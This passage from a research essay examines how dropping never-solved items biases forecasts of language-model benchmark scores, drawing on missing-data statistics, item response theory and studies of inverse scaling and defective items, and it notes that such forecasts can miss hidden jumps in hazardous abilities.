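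The same version includes a variant that clusters the items, extrapolates every cluster and adds up the results, with no map-back. Its mean error was 2.24 points, compared with 3.96 for dropping items and mapping back without an anchor. The spline has since reduced the unanchored error to 2.65, but there is still no sign that dropping items helps a forecaster who has no anchor.

A developer catching up with its competitors can usually find an anchor, but if it is training the strongest model yet, no existing model has scores in the range the new one is expected to reach. It could use its own previous flagship, but that would fix the curve only at lower scores. The errors without an anchor are then a better guide to how accurate its forecast will be.

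This limits the method's use for hazard warnings. An anchor model corrects the forecast for the dropped items because it has already solved some of them, so the forecast is most accurate for jumps that have already happened in another developer's model. If the dropped items tested a dangerous ability, the anchor would already have it, and a developer could find that out by testing the anchor directly.

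Independent work on a related problem suggests the same conclusion. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, tested eleven ways of estimating a model's full benchmark score from its results on a few items. The methods learn from source models that have results on every item, much as a map-back learns from small models and an anchor. The study covered 19 benchmarks, with at least 84 models for each. The methods used the target models' results on only 50 items.

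A regression on 50 random items had an average error of 2.9 points when the source and target models were a random split of the same collection. Using the average score on the 50 items as the estimate gave an error of 4.8 points. Zhang and colleagues then used the weakest half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets. The regression's error rose to 13.6 points, while the simple average's error was 4.6. With 200 items, the regression was still off by 11.1 points.

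These error sizes cannot be applied to Clustering-On-Difficulty, because a subset of 50 to 200 items leaves much more to estimate than one that contains 77% of MATH, and the regression handles items differently from a spline. But in both cases, a relation between part of a benchmark and the whole, learned from weaker models, gets less reliable when the target is stronger than all of them. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the one learned method that still beat the simple average used the random sample to correct its own predictions. This correction is possible because a random sample gives every item some chance of selection, a condition known as overlap. A filter that always removes never-solved items violates this condition.

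### Whether dropped items move with the kept ones

Estimating the full score from the kept items depends on accuracy on the dropped items following accuracy on the kept ones. Xu and colleagues argue that the two groups differ in difficulty but usually contain the same types of question, so a model that does better on one should do better on the other. They also think that predictability is a property of the items and that another developer could reuse the same subset for a new model.

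Their main evidence is that different models lie close to the same curve. Qwen2-72B has different training data from the ByteDance models. In the earlier version of the paper, they also tried an in-house model with a different architecture as the anchor. The mean error was 1.63 points, against 1.59 with Qwen2-72B. If the relation between kept and dropped items varied a lot between model families, an outside anchor should have made the forecast worse.

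With the anchor, the mean error of the piecewise curve fell from 5.17 to 3.60 points, a larger improvement in points than Clustering-On-Difficulty itself achieved. The error of the simple exponential curve barely changed, from 3.10 to 3.08, so the paper is only half right in reporting that the rival methods gained nothing from the anchor. If neither had gained, that would suggest that the relation between subset and full set is more stable than the relation between compute and score.

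BBH provides some support for the idea. The forecast drops almost half of its items, yet the error is below one point even without an anchor. MATH loses only about a quarter of its items and has a much larger unanchored error. A plausible explanation is that the dropped BBH items are of all difficulties, so their average tracks that of the remaining items, while the dropped MATH items are mostly hard ones that small models have barely begun to solve. Two benchmarks aren't enough to establish this, and the share of dropped items can't explain everything, because GSM8K loses few items and still has an unanchored error of 3.10 points. If the explanation is right, though, the map-back is least reliable for hard dropped items, which matter most for hidden dangers.

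A small error in the full score can hide many errors on individual items. MATH has 5,000 items, so an error of 0.79 points is a net error of about 40 items. The forecast might have been wrong about 40 items and right about all the others. The error would be the same if the target had solved 540 items that the forecast implied it would fail, and failed 500 that the forecast implied it would solve.

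The earlier stages of the method are more informative because they produce a separate forecast for each cluster of kept items. A safety team could look up the predicted pass rate for the cluster that contains a worrying item. The method produces no such forecast for the dropped items, which only count toward the estimated total.

More attempts could shrink the group of never-solved items with little extra compute. Xu and colleagues estimate that, for a benchmark that takes a million tokens to run once, 100 attempts use about 0.002% as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 attempts would use 0.2%, but the filter might still drop the newly solved items for showing too little growth. Xu and colleagues concede that extrapolating each item separately tends to be more reliable when the target model has only about 10 billion parameters, because the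 models available for clustering are then so small that they fail much of the benchmark.

### Other models, later training and other tests

The results were weaker for a mixture-of-experts model, a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token.

The forecasts were also less accurate after continued pretraining, in which a developer trains the model further on high-quality data. The 70-billion-parameter model received another trillion tokens of this data, and the small models received proportionally less. With the clusters from the first test, the mean error was 2.18 points. The forecast was 3.67 points too high on MATH and 4.76 points too low on TriviaQA.

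Xu and colleagues suggest that TriviaQA was hard to forecast because the new data did not improve scores on it. But the target model's score rose from 80.66% to 84.05%, while the forecast was 79.29%. Perhaps the data helped the large target model but not the small ones. If so, the method missed a real but modest improvement that appeared only at scale, though on a trivia benchmark rather than in a dangerous capability.

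All these tests used models without instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. Xu and colleagues left it out because even a small amount can change benchmark scores a lot. The forecasts are therefore for an intermediate product, not the model that people will use.

The paper leaves out multiple-choice tests that compare the probabilities of the listed options, because a model's score on them can differ from its real pass rate. The derivation also assumes that a model answers directly and that each question has a single correct answer. When a model reasons at length first, or can reach a solution in many ways, the loss on one reference answer doesn't determine the pass rate. The method still worked reasonably well on mathematics benchmarks, where models write out their reasoning, but the theory doesn't explain why. Clusters also need enough items to give stable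 averages, and the smallest benchmark in the test had 500. Evaluations of dangerous abilities with only a few dozen long, open-ended tasks would be too small for the method.

The paper recommends that benchmark designers either screen out unpredictable clusters or add more items of the same kind. For a safety test, adding items is much better, because more hard items would give forecasters a better chance of seeing the first signs of a trend. If the designers remove the unpredictable items, nobody will have results on them even after the target has been trained.

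## When leaving items out biases a forecast

Statisticians have long studied how to estimate an average when some values are missing, as when people don't answer a pollster's call or patients leave a medical trial early. They have worked out how large the resulting error is, and when the observed cases contain any information about the missing ones. Their results also apply to benchmark forecasts, but a forecaster has less to work with than a pollster, because there are no results yet from the target model on any item.

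### The gap between the kept items and the full score

For each item, let S be the list of the small models' pass rates and Y the target model's pass rate. R equals 1 if the selection rule keeps the item and 0 if it drops it. As before, the full score F is a weighted average of the target's accuracy on the kept items, K, and on the dropped ones, D, with f now standing for the share of items kept:

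F = f × K + (1 − f) × D

Subtracting this from K gives the gap between the kept score and the full score:

K − F = (1 − f) × (K − D)

The gap between a target's score on the kept items and its score on all items is small if the rule drops few items, or if the target does about equally well on the kept and dropped items. Xu and colleagues' filter keeps 77% of MATH. If a target solved 60% of the kept items and 10% of the dropped ones, its score on the kept items would be 11.5 points higher than its full score.

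Forecasters expect such a gap and allow for it, so the gap is not itself a forecast error. With asterisks for predicted values, the error is

F − F* = f × (K − K*) + (1 − f) × (D − D*)

A map-back never produces D* explicitly, but a forecast for the kept items and a forecast for the full benchmark together imply it, so we can trace where an error came from. On GSM8K, Xu and colleagues' forecast was off by 0.31 points on the kept items and by 2.68 points on the full score. The kept items can account for at most 0.31 points of the full-score error, so at least 2.37 points came from the dropped items.

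A forecasting method is biased only if such errors lean the same way over many models and benchmarks.

### The same gap as a correlation

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, expresses the gap differently:

K − F = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between R and Y over all the items, and σ is the standard deviation of Y. The average of R is f, so K is the average of R × Y divided by f. Subtracting F from K leaves the covariance of R and Y, divided by f. That covariance equals f(1 − f)(K − D), which gives the earlier formula. It also equals ρ times the standard deviations of R and Y, which are √(f(1 − f)) and σ, and this gives Meng's version. The derivation assumes nothing about how the selection happened, so the formula is exact for any sample, as the survey review *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) also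 points out.

The advantage of ρ is that it can be compared with its typical size under random selection. If a forecaster chose items at random from a benchmark of N items, ρ would average zero and its typical size would be about 1/√N, or 0.1 for 100 items and 0.014 for 5,000. Values well above this are a sign that the rule favours items on which the target does well.

Even a tiny correlation can make an estimate much less accurate when the population is large. Using a survey on the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimates that ρ was about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. At that value, an estimate of his vote share based on answers from 2.3 million voters, 1% of the electorate, would be no more accurate than one from a simple random sample of about 400.

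Benchmarks are much smaller than electorates, and forecasters usually keep a large share of the items, so they lose less than pollsters do. But adding more items under the same rule makes the estimate more precise without reducing its bias. In the MATH illustration, the gap of 11.5 points is about 14 times the standard error of a score on 3,850 kept items. If the benchmark were a tenth of the size, the gap would be the same but only 4.5 times the standard error. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives the general pattern for close elections. With f and ρ fixed, the error measured in standard errors grows with the square root of the sample size.

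However, ρ does not measure hidden jumps. If the target does so well on the dropped items that D catches up with K, ρ is zero and the kept score equals the full score, even though the dropped items may have gone from 0% to 60%. In that case, ρ changes because the target's results on the dropped items change, while the rule for dropping items stays the same. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a comment on the use of Meng's formula for vaccination surveys, makes a similar point: a rise in the correlation need not mean that the sampling has changed. It also notes that the formula covers only errors from sampling. In a capability forecast, extrapolating the results on the kept items adds another error.

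### Three kinds of missing data

Whether a forecaster can correct for the dropped items depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases, building on Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976). The textbook section *1.2 Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates them with a weighing scale.

Data are missing completely at random when every item has the same chance of being missing, as when a scale's batteries run out and some objects go unweighed. A forecaster who dropped test items at random would create missing data of this kind.

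Values are missing at random, as opposed to missing completely at random, if their chance of being missing depends only on recorded data. For example, a weighing scale might fail more often on a soft surface. If the record includes the surface for every object, and failures on each type of surface are random, an analyst can compare objects placed on the same type of surface. The equivalent for a benchmark is a rule that leaves out items based only on the small models' scores.

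Values are missing not at random if neither description fits, as when the scale fails more often with heavy objects. A forecaster would cause this by dropping items based on the target's own score. Van Adrichem and colleagues did something similar when they excluded cases where every model scored zero.

In *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that statisticians had used "missing at random" inconsistently. Rubin's definition requires the condition to hold only for the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, whereas most later authors require it to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. They also found that Rubin's original paper didn't mention "missing completely at random".

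A selection rule that uses only small-model scores meets even the stricter definition. In symbols,

P(R = 1 | S, Y) = P(R = 1 | S)

For a fixed rule, both sides are always 0 or 1. If every small model failed every attempt at an item, the rule drops the item, whether the target will solve it every time or never. Once the forecaster knows S, learning Y would not help predict R.

The dropped items are mostly harder, and the target will probably do worse on them, so R and Y are correlated, and ρ measures how strongly. But the correlation comes entirely through S, which the forecaster has for every item. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that analysts can avoid selection bias in this situation by taking the known chances of selection into account. According to Rubin, analysts who use likelihood or Bayesian methods can even ignore the process behind the missing data, as long as its parameters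 are distinct from the ones they want to estimate.

Forecasters who drop items do so systematically, but their selection is open to inspection, and anyone with the small models' scores can reproduce it.

### No kept item is like a never-solved one

Data missing at random are useful only if comparable data remain. Suppose 100 items have identical small-model scores, and a forecaster randomly keeps 60 of them. Once the target model exists, its results on those 60 will be a fair guide to its results on the other 40. A fixed rule based on these scores doesn't allow this comparison, because it keeps either all the items with a given set of scores or none of them.

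The full score is an average over all the patterns of small-model scores that occur in the benchmark:

F = Σ P(S = s) × E(Y | S = s)

If the rule keeps a pattern s, the target's results on the items with that pattern give an estimate of E(Y | S = s), their average pass rate. The rule keeps no items with the all-zeros pattern, so there is no estimate for it.

Overlap, which many statisticians call positivity, rules out this situation by requiring P(R = 1 | S) to be above zero for every pattern that occurs. In *A case study of causal mediation using Bayesian nonparametrics and semiparametric corrections*, Zhang and Daniels (2026) assume overlap when they analyze a weight-loss trial in which 121 participants were missing their final weight. They explain that without overlap, the complete data would be unidentifiable even if the missing values were missing at random, because there would be no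 observed counterparts to fill them in from. "Unidentifiable" means that no amount of data of the same kind would settle the answer. Both *On Inverse Probability Weighting for Nonmonotone Missing at Random Data* (2014) and *Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) treat a positive chance of being observed as necessary.

Two target models could have identical results on every kept item even if one solves all the never-solved items and the other solves none. A forecaster who has only the small models' scores and the target's results on the kept items would have the same data in both cases, so no calculation on those data could distinguish the two models.

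Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial has an entry threshold. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) discusses HIV trials that admit only people whose count of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, is below a set level. Such a trial has no data on how the treatment works above that level. Even if researchers knew exactly how the treatment effect varies with cell count below the threshold, many different patterns above it would fit the data equally well.

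The paper lists several ways of coping, and forecasters have used close relatives of three of them:

- Researchers can restrict the question to the people for whom they have data. OpenAI did this when it published forecasts for the HumanEval problems it had kept and none for the 15 it had set aside.
- They can extend the fitted relation past the threshold and assume that it still holds there. Xu and colleagues' map-back does this when it has no anchor.
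- They can bring in outside information about the missing region, which is the role of an anchor model.

Of these methods, only outside information adds facts about the dropped items. Weighting the kept items more heavily can't correct for dropped items that have no similar kept items. Bounds and Heckman's selection model don't need similar items, but bounds give wide intervals and Heckman's model requires extra assumptions.

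The failure of overlap is less serious for items close to the cutoff. Suppose a rule keeps an item if one small model solves it at least once in 100 attempts. An item with a true pass rate of 0.5% has a 39% chance of being kept. Chance largely determines which of these items the rule keeps, so the kept ones are a good guide to how pass rates on the dropped ones will change. An item with a true pass rate of one in a million has only about a one in 10,000 chance of being kept, so the kept items will almost certainly include nothing like it. Both kinds of dropped item have a recorded score of zero, so the forecaster can't tell which ones were near misses.

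### There are no target scores to begin with

Pollsters have answers from the people who responded, but a capability forecaster has no values of Y, even for the kept items. The forecaster therefore faces an extrapolation problem as well as a non-response problem, and solving one would not solve the other.

Overlap between the kept and omitted items would remove the selection bias. For example, a forecaster could keep a random tenth of the items that no small model has solved, and the results on those would be representative of the rest. But those results would arrive only after the larger model was trained. Until then, the forecaster would have only the small models' scores on these items, which are all zero, and so would still have no trend to extend.

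Extrapolation can also fail when the target model has already been tested on some items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found this with small samples of items, and *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) reports the same pattern for samples of a tenth of a benchmark. All but one of the methods that relied on patterns among weaker models did worse on the strongest 30% of models than the plain average of a random sample of questions. The exception, a weighting method, was less accurate than the others when the models it learned from were similar to the ones it was tested on. Before the target model is trained, a forecaster doesn't have even these partial results.

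Unlike pollsters, who may never get answers from people who refuse to respond, developers can see what a forecast missed by running the dropped items on the finished target model, which takes little compute.

### Which way the forecast misses

Never-solved items tend to push the result above the forecast. If a forecast assumes that the target will fail all of them, they can only make it too low, because a pass rate can't be negative. If it allows for some progress, as a map-back does, it can also be too high when the items are harder than expected.

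Items that the rule keeps by mistake bias the forecast in the opposite direction. Measured pass rates are noisy, so some items appear to improve with scale only because the larger of the small models scored well on them by chance. A rule that selects for rising scores will favour these items. Statisticians call the resulting bias the winner's curse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) defines its size as the difference between the estimated value of a selected option and its true value.

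Suppose every model, whatever its size, solves each item 5% of the time. Each of two small models attempts every item 100 times, and the rule keeps the items on which the larger model scored higher. The rule keeps about 43% of the items, and scores on those items appear to rise by about 2.8 points on average. A forecaster who extended that line over three more steps of the same size would predict a further rise of more than 8 points, even though the true success rate would still be 5%.

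Items that are getting worse can also enter the predictable subset. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses AI systems that test changes to themselves and accept those that seem to help. Suppose a change lowers performance by an amount e, and the measurement noise has a standard deviation of e. The change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement will be too high by 1.53e on average. Similarly, a benchmark item with a slowly falling pass rate could appear to rise by about half the size of its real decline, and so be included in the subset.

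Xu and colleagues' method could have this bias because it uses the same small models to select items and fit the curves. The method also groups items by their noisy scores, which tends to put items with similar random errors together, so averaging over a cluster doesn't fully remove the bias. The effect is probably small with eight models and 100 attempts on each of three checkpoints. It would be larger if a developer tested each item only a few times, and using separate attempts for selection and fitting would reduce it.

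The same noise deflates scores at the bottom of the scale. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) shows that among models with the same true performance, those near the top of a leaderboard tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones. For items, this means that a recorded score of zero is on average a little below the true pass rate. This gap is too small to explain a large unexpected rise by itself. After 100 failures in 100 attempts, the true rate is unlikely to be above 3%, so if the target solves half of the never-solved items, nearly all of the rise is real.

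Backtested forecasts have missed in both directions. They were too high for GPT-4 on the easiest HumanEval problems. For Xu and colleagues' model after continued pretraining, they were too high on MATH and too low on TriviaQA. None of these cases isolates the effect of leaving items out, and changes in the training data could also explain the misses on MATH and TriviaQA. In theory, then, there are two opposing tendencies, but it isn't clear which is usually stronger.

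### An example with 100 items

Suppose a benchmark has 100 items and a selection rule keeps 70 of them. The scaling curves predict that the target will solve 60% of those 70. The forecaster assumes that it will solve 10% of the 30 dropped items, so the forecast for the full score is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.45.

Of the dropped items, 20 were never solved and 10 were erratic. When the target is ready, it attempts every item once. The table shows how many items the forecast implied the target would solve, and two possible results.

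| Items | Number | Forecast | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 70 | 42 | 42 | 34 |
| Never-solved | 20 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| Erratic | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 100 | 45 | 53 | 45 |

In result A, the forecast for the kept items is right, but the target solves half of the never-solved items. The full score is 0.53, which is 0.08 above the forecast. The error formula gives the same difference, since the target solves 37% of the dropped items instead of 10%, and 0.3 × 0.27 is about 0.08.

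Because the dropped items jumped, the gap between the kept score and the full score is 7 points instead of the expected 15, and Meng's correlation is 0.21 instead of the forecast 0.46. By that measure, the kept items have become more representative.

In result B, the never-solved items do just as well, but the target solves only 34 of the kept items, or 49%. This could happen if 16 of the kept items had trended upward by luck and the target solved 10% of those instead of the predicted 60%. The forecast was eight items too high for the kept group and eight too low for the dropped group. The full score is 0.45, exactly as predicted, so the forecast would look perfect in a backtest that compared only full scores. The correlation is now 0.11, about what a lottery would produce with 100 items.

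This kind of partial cancellation seems to have happened in practice. When Xu and colleagues tried the standard version of their clustering algorithm on BBH, the forecast was off by 2.12 points on the kept items but only 0.65 on the full benchmark. If that version kept about half of the items, as their improved version did, the error on the kept items alone would have moved the full score by about 1.1 points, so an opposite error on the dropped items must have offset part of it.

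### Hazardous items within the average

Suppose that five of the 20 never-solved items are hazardous. In both results, the target solves ten of the 20. Those ten could include all five hazardous items, which would have gone from 0 to 1, or they could all be harmless. Either way, the full score is 0.53 in result A and 0.45 in result B.

A forecast's average can therefore be biased without the forecast missing a dangerous ability, and vice versa. In result A, the target solves ten harmless items, so the forecast is off by eight points even though no dangerous ability has appeared. In result B, the target solves all five hazardous items and has gained every ability the safety team was worried about, but the forecast average is exactly right.

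Meng's formula can quantify this difference because it works for any quantity that can be averaged over the items. Suppose a safety team wants to know what share of the benchmark consists of hazardous items that the target can solve. If the target solves all five, the true share is 5%, but the estimate from the kept items is zero whatever the target can do, because none of them is hazardous. The correlation with R is −0.35 for this quantity, compared with +0.21 for the ordinary score in result A and +0.11 in result B. Estimates from the same 70 items are therefore too high for the target's general ability and too low for its dangerous abilities. Meng points out that a dataset can be of very high quality for one purpose and useless for another.

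A better way of mapping back to the full score would fix only the bias, because it would still produce a single overall score. A team that forecast the five hazardous items separately, by any method, could get a useful warning even if the forecast of the full score was badly biased.

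## Records of how benchmark items behave as models grow

The 100-item example assumed that the target would solve half of the never-solved items. For real benchmarks, the evidence has to come from records of how scores on tasks and questions changed as models got larger. These records contain many irregular scores, but few studies have followed the same items long enough to show how many of those scores eventually rise.

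### What became of the 29 dropped tasks

Lourie and colleagues sorted the 46 tasks into six groups by looking at plots of score against loss. On predictable tasks, scores rose and stayed close to the trend. On noisy tasks, they rose with wide scatter. Scores on nonmonotonic tasks switched between rising and falling, and scores on inverse tasks fell as loss improved. On trendless tasks, scores were flat or too noisy to show a trend. On breakthrough tasks, scores started flat, rose abruptly and then levelled off.

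*Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws* (Robertson, 2025) lists the tasks in each group. The table compares this list with the 17 tasks that Gadre and colleagues kept because small models already beat chance on them.

| Group | All tasks | Kept | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Trendless | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Noisy | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Nonmonotonic | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Inverse | 4 | 0 | 4 |
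| Breakthrough | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 46 | 17 | 29 |

The selection rule removed 22 of the 28 irregular tasks, including all the trendless and inverse ones. It also removed seven tasks that later improved predictably, including two versions of MMLU. A hidden jump would appear as an abrupt rise. Only two tasks had one, a set of computer science problems and PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, and the rule kept both. That is mildly reassuring, but the rule was applied at 154 million parameters, and the two tasks passed probably because their scores had already begun to rise by that size. The record also stops at 6.9 billion parameters, so some of the trendless tasks may have started improving at larger sizes.

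Some of the inverse tasks probably did improve. Three of the four are exam sections from AGIEval, and overall AGIEval scores rose regularly enough for Xu and colleagues to forecast their 70-billion-parameter model's score closely using an anchor. But a good forecast for the whole benchmark doesn't guarantee that these three sections recovered.

"Predictable" is also a label applied in hindsight, because Lourie and colleagues judged the shape of the whole curve, while a forecaster sees only the lower part. HellaSwag is in the predictable group, but two of the three forecasts that Gadre and colleagues made for it missed badly.

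Robertson objects that the sorting used no numerical cut-off, and reran it four times on the same plots with OpenAI's o3 model. A very strict prompt produced 3 predictable tasks, another prompt produced 23, and a third, run twice, produced 24 and then 30. The 39% figure is therefore uncertain, but the disagreement is mostly about borderline cases. Sixteen tasks were classed as not predictable every time, both by Lourie and colleagues and in all four o3 runs: the nine trendless ones, the four inverse ones and three of the nonmonotonic ones. Gadre and colleagues' rule excluded all 16.

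### Is predictability a property of the item?

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten of the tasks with results from DataDecide, a second collection of models, using those with 20 million to 1 billion parameters. On three of the ten, the trend depended on the collection. CommonsenseQA was nonmonotonic in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean scaling curve in DataDecide. BoolQ showed a trend in Gadre and colleagues' results but none in DataDecide. MMLU rose in both, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

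The two projects trained their models on several of the same datasets but tested them with different prompts and different numbers of worked examples. Gadre and colleagues also gave fewer answer choices on CommonsenseQA. A forecaster who drops erratic tasks would drop CommonsenseQA under one setup and keep it under the other.

The DataDecide models covered too narrow a range of loss, which hid the trend on BoolQ. Other dropped items may also show no trend only because the small models were too similar to one another. Adding somewhat larger models to the fit might be enough to reveal one.

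These results partly conflict with Xu and colleagues' view that predictability is a property of the items. The relation they found between the kept items and the full benchmark can still hold across models even if individual tasks behave differently when the prompt or answer options change. A developer who reuses a predictable subset should probably also reuse its test format and recheck the trends on its own models.

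Better support for the idea that difficulty carries over comes from item response theory, a method from educational testing. Its simplest version gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a correct answer to

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

In item response theory, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026) applied this theory to 6,612 model checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks in *Item Response Scaling Laws*. Modeling every pair of model and question separately would require about 249 million estimates, but modeling the traits of each model and each question requires only tens of thousands. After a one-time calibration on existing results, 50 questions per benchmark were enough to match or beat the decision accuracy of the usual methods. This would be hard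 to explain if question difficulty changed a lot from one model to the next.

The theory is much less useful for items that the small models have never solved. Suppose one question is 7 units harder than the best small model's ability and another is 20 units harder. The model's chance of success is about 0.09% on the first and practically zero on the second, so it will usually fail all 100 of 100 attempts on both. If the target model's ability is 8 units higher, it will solve the first question 73% of the time and the second almost never. Difficulty may well be a stable property of both questions, but the small models' results don't show what it is.

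### Questions that get worse or never improve

A task can look regular even when small models do better than large ones on some of its questions. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five ordinary benchmarks. The large models did better than the small ones on 48.1% of the problems and worse on 7.7% (115 problems). 17.3% of the problems were solved by every model, and 9.8% by none. The share of problems on which small models did better ranged from 3.9% on science and mathematics questions from MMLU to 11.3% on BoolQ.

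Hakim called a problem inverse if the small models' average score was higher than the large models'. Each model answered each problem only once, so some problems met this definition by chance. Picking problems this way also exaggerates the average gap between the two groups, which was 28 points.

Hakim then asked seven models to answer the 115 problems in under 50 words for mathematics and under 10 for reading comprehension. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models lost only about 3 points. The gap shrank by two-thirds, and the large models overtook the small ones on the GSM8K and MMLU problems. Shorter answers didn't help on BoolQ. Hakim calls the two-thirds reduction an upper bound, because the experiment's large models were chosen partly for their tendency to overthink. Even so, some inverse scaling evidently comes from how models respond to a prompt.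 This matters for safety because a large model may have an ability that its falling score doesn't reflect, and a user could bring it out by changing the prompt.

Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Scale*, looked for the same pattern in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared smaller and larger models within each of four families, 19 models in all, on subtasks with at least 20 questions. They counted a comparison as inverse if the smaller model answered at least five more questions correctly. This happened in 375 of 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. When they compared only the smallest and largest model of each family, it happened in 9 of 666, or 1.4%. Most of the reversals are therefore local dips, and a forecaster whose small models happened to fall in a dip could mistake it for a lasting decline.

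Such curves can be rough. On Mechanics of Materials, a university-level subtask, the eight models in one family scored 28%, 48%, 45%, 31%, 52%, 59%, 62% and 28%, from smallest to largest. The unrounded percentages fit a set of 29 questions, for which chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 9 points. The smaller changes may be noise, but the final drop of ten questions is harder to explain that way. Only 133 of the 375 cases would pass a conventional significance test, even before correcting for the thousands of comparisons. However, 13 subtasks showed inverse scaling in at least three of the four families, which suggests that some of the inverse scaling is real.

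Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the smaller model's median lead from eight questions to zero, though the lead persisted in about a quarter of cases. In Hakim's experiment, by contrast, less reasoning helped. The winner's curse may partly explain these results, since both studies selected cases by the gap they showed under one prompt. Luck alone would not explain why Hakim's large models gained so much more than the small ones lost.

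Items that stay flat seem to be more common than items that get worse. Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, tested 26 vision-language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and varied the resolution of the images. They made a separate record for each question and model series, 19,890 in all. In 30.7% of the records, accuracy averaged below 20%. In these, the probability of the correct answer was 1.4 points higher in the quarter of the tests that used the most compute than in the quarter that used the least. In records with accuracy between 20% and 90%, the difference was 23.9 points.

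The small gain partly results from how the low-scoring group was defined. Zhao and colleagues averaged scores over all model sizes, including the largest, so a question that went from always wrong to always right halfway up would have landed in the middle group. The average also hides movement in both directions, since 32.1% of the low-scoring records gained more than 5 points and 27.8% lost more than 5. Compute here means the amount of computation needed to run a model on an image, which depends on model size and image resolution, rather than the amount used to train it.

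Still, the flat questions tended to cluster by skill. Zhao and colleagues estimated an error floor for each combination of skill and image type, meaning the error rate that would remain however large the model and however detailed the image. The skill required explained about 37% of the variation in this floor, and the type of image about 8%. The floor was close to zero for most text reading but 78% for reasoning about scenes in aerial and satellite pictures. If the same holds for dangerous tasks, a selection rule could remove every item that depends on a particular skill, leaving no easier items from which to forecast that skill.

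### Faulty items and hard ones

Accuracy on some items stays flat as models grow because the question is defective. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) distinguishes four defects: a wrong answer key, faulty grading, ambiguity, and a question that tests something other than the intended skill. Each can look like irregular scaling. When the key is wrong, better models lose marks for correct answers, which looks like inverse scaling, and middling models may outscore strong ones on an ambiguous question.

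SIQA, a benchmark about social situations, is one of the 46 tasks, and the software that Gadre and colleagues used for at least some of their tests had wrong answers for it. Lourie and colleagues noticed the errors and write that they left SIQA out of their analysis, yet it appears in Robertson's list as a noisy task. In Saxena and colleagues' study, three people checked 127 questions that a smaller model had answered correctly and a larger one had not. By majority vote, 15.7% were ambiguous or had bad answer keys, so defects explain some of these reversals but far from all of them.

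Dropping a defective item hides no danger, so it would help to separate defective items from hard ones before the target model is trained. Hardy and colleagues' method compares each item with the others, because models that do well on one question should tend to do well on another that tests the same skill. For each pair, the method finds the rising curve that best predicts results on one item from results on the other, and calculates how much of the variation the curve explains. It makes this number negative if models that do well on one item tend to do badly on the other. Human reviewers first check the items with the lowest averages over all their pairs.

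This method can catch erratic items with a wrong answer key, but it can't distinguish broken items from hard ones when no model has solved them. If every small model fails an item, its results don't vary, and the method sets its relation to every other item to zero. A sound question that is too hard therefore gets the same score as a broken one. To tell them apart, someone has to read the question and check its answer, or wait for a model that can solve it.

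### Tests that began near zero

Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines, is close to a long-running test of what happens to items that no model has solved. Its makers accepted only questions that the leading models of the time had failed. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025, the best score on the full set was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools.

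Choosing questions because models failed them makes the first score artificially low, so luck alone would produce some recovery, but it can't account for 66 points. The later score also limits how many of the questions can be defective. Selecting failed questions will pick up some with wrong answer keys, but if a model can match the key on about three-quarters of the selected questions, most must have been sound and merely too hard. Older benchmarks may be different, since the few questions that strong models still fail could easily be mostly defective.

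Scores on two other tests rose about as fast. One, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025), and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% thirteen months later. Two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21% in Anthropic's comparison, so scores also vary widely among current models.

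*AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviews Todd's own forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but models reached 94% by September.

These three tests make it hard to argue that items near zero can safely be ignored because they will stay there. They are much weaker evidence that performance jumps as compute grows. Todd's forecast was a personal judgement about future progress, not a scaling curve fitted to small models. The latest score on Humanity's Last Exam was achieved with tools, and the one on the Remote Labor Index at a high effort setting, which lets the model do more work on each project. Training methods also changed, which can matter a lot, since GPT-4o and o3 have similar loss but different capability scores. A developer who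 trained small models with the new methods and gave them the same tools might have predicted part of the rise. Two scores more than a year apart also can't show whether performance rose suddenly or steadily between them. To find a jump with compute, researchers would need to test models of several sizes, all trained the same way, on the same items under the same conditions.

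## Experiments on whether unsolved items can be forecast

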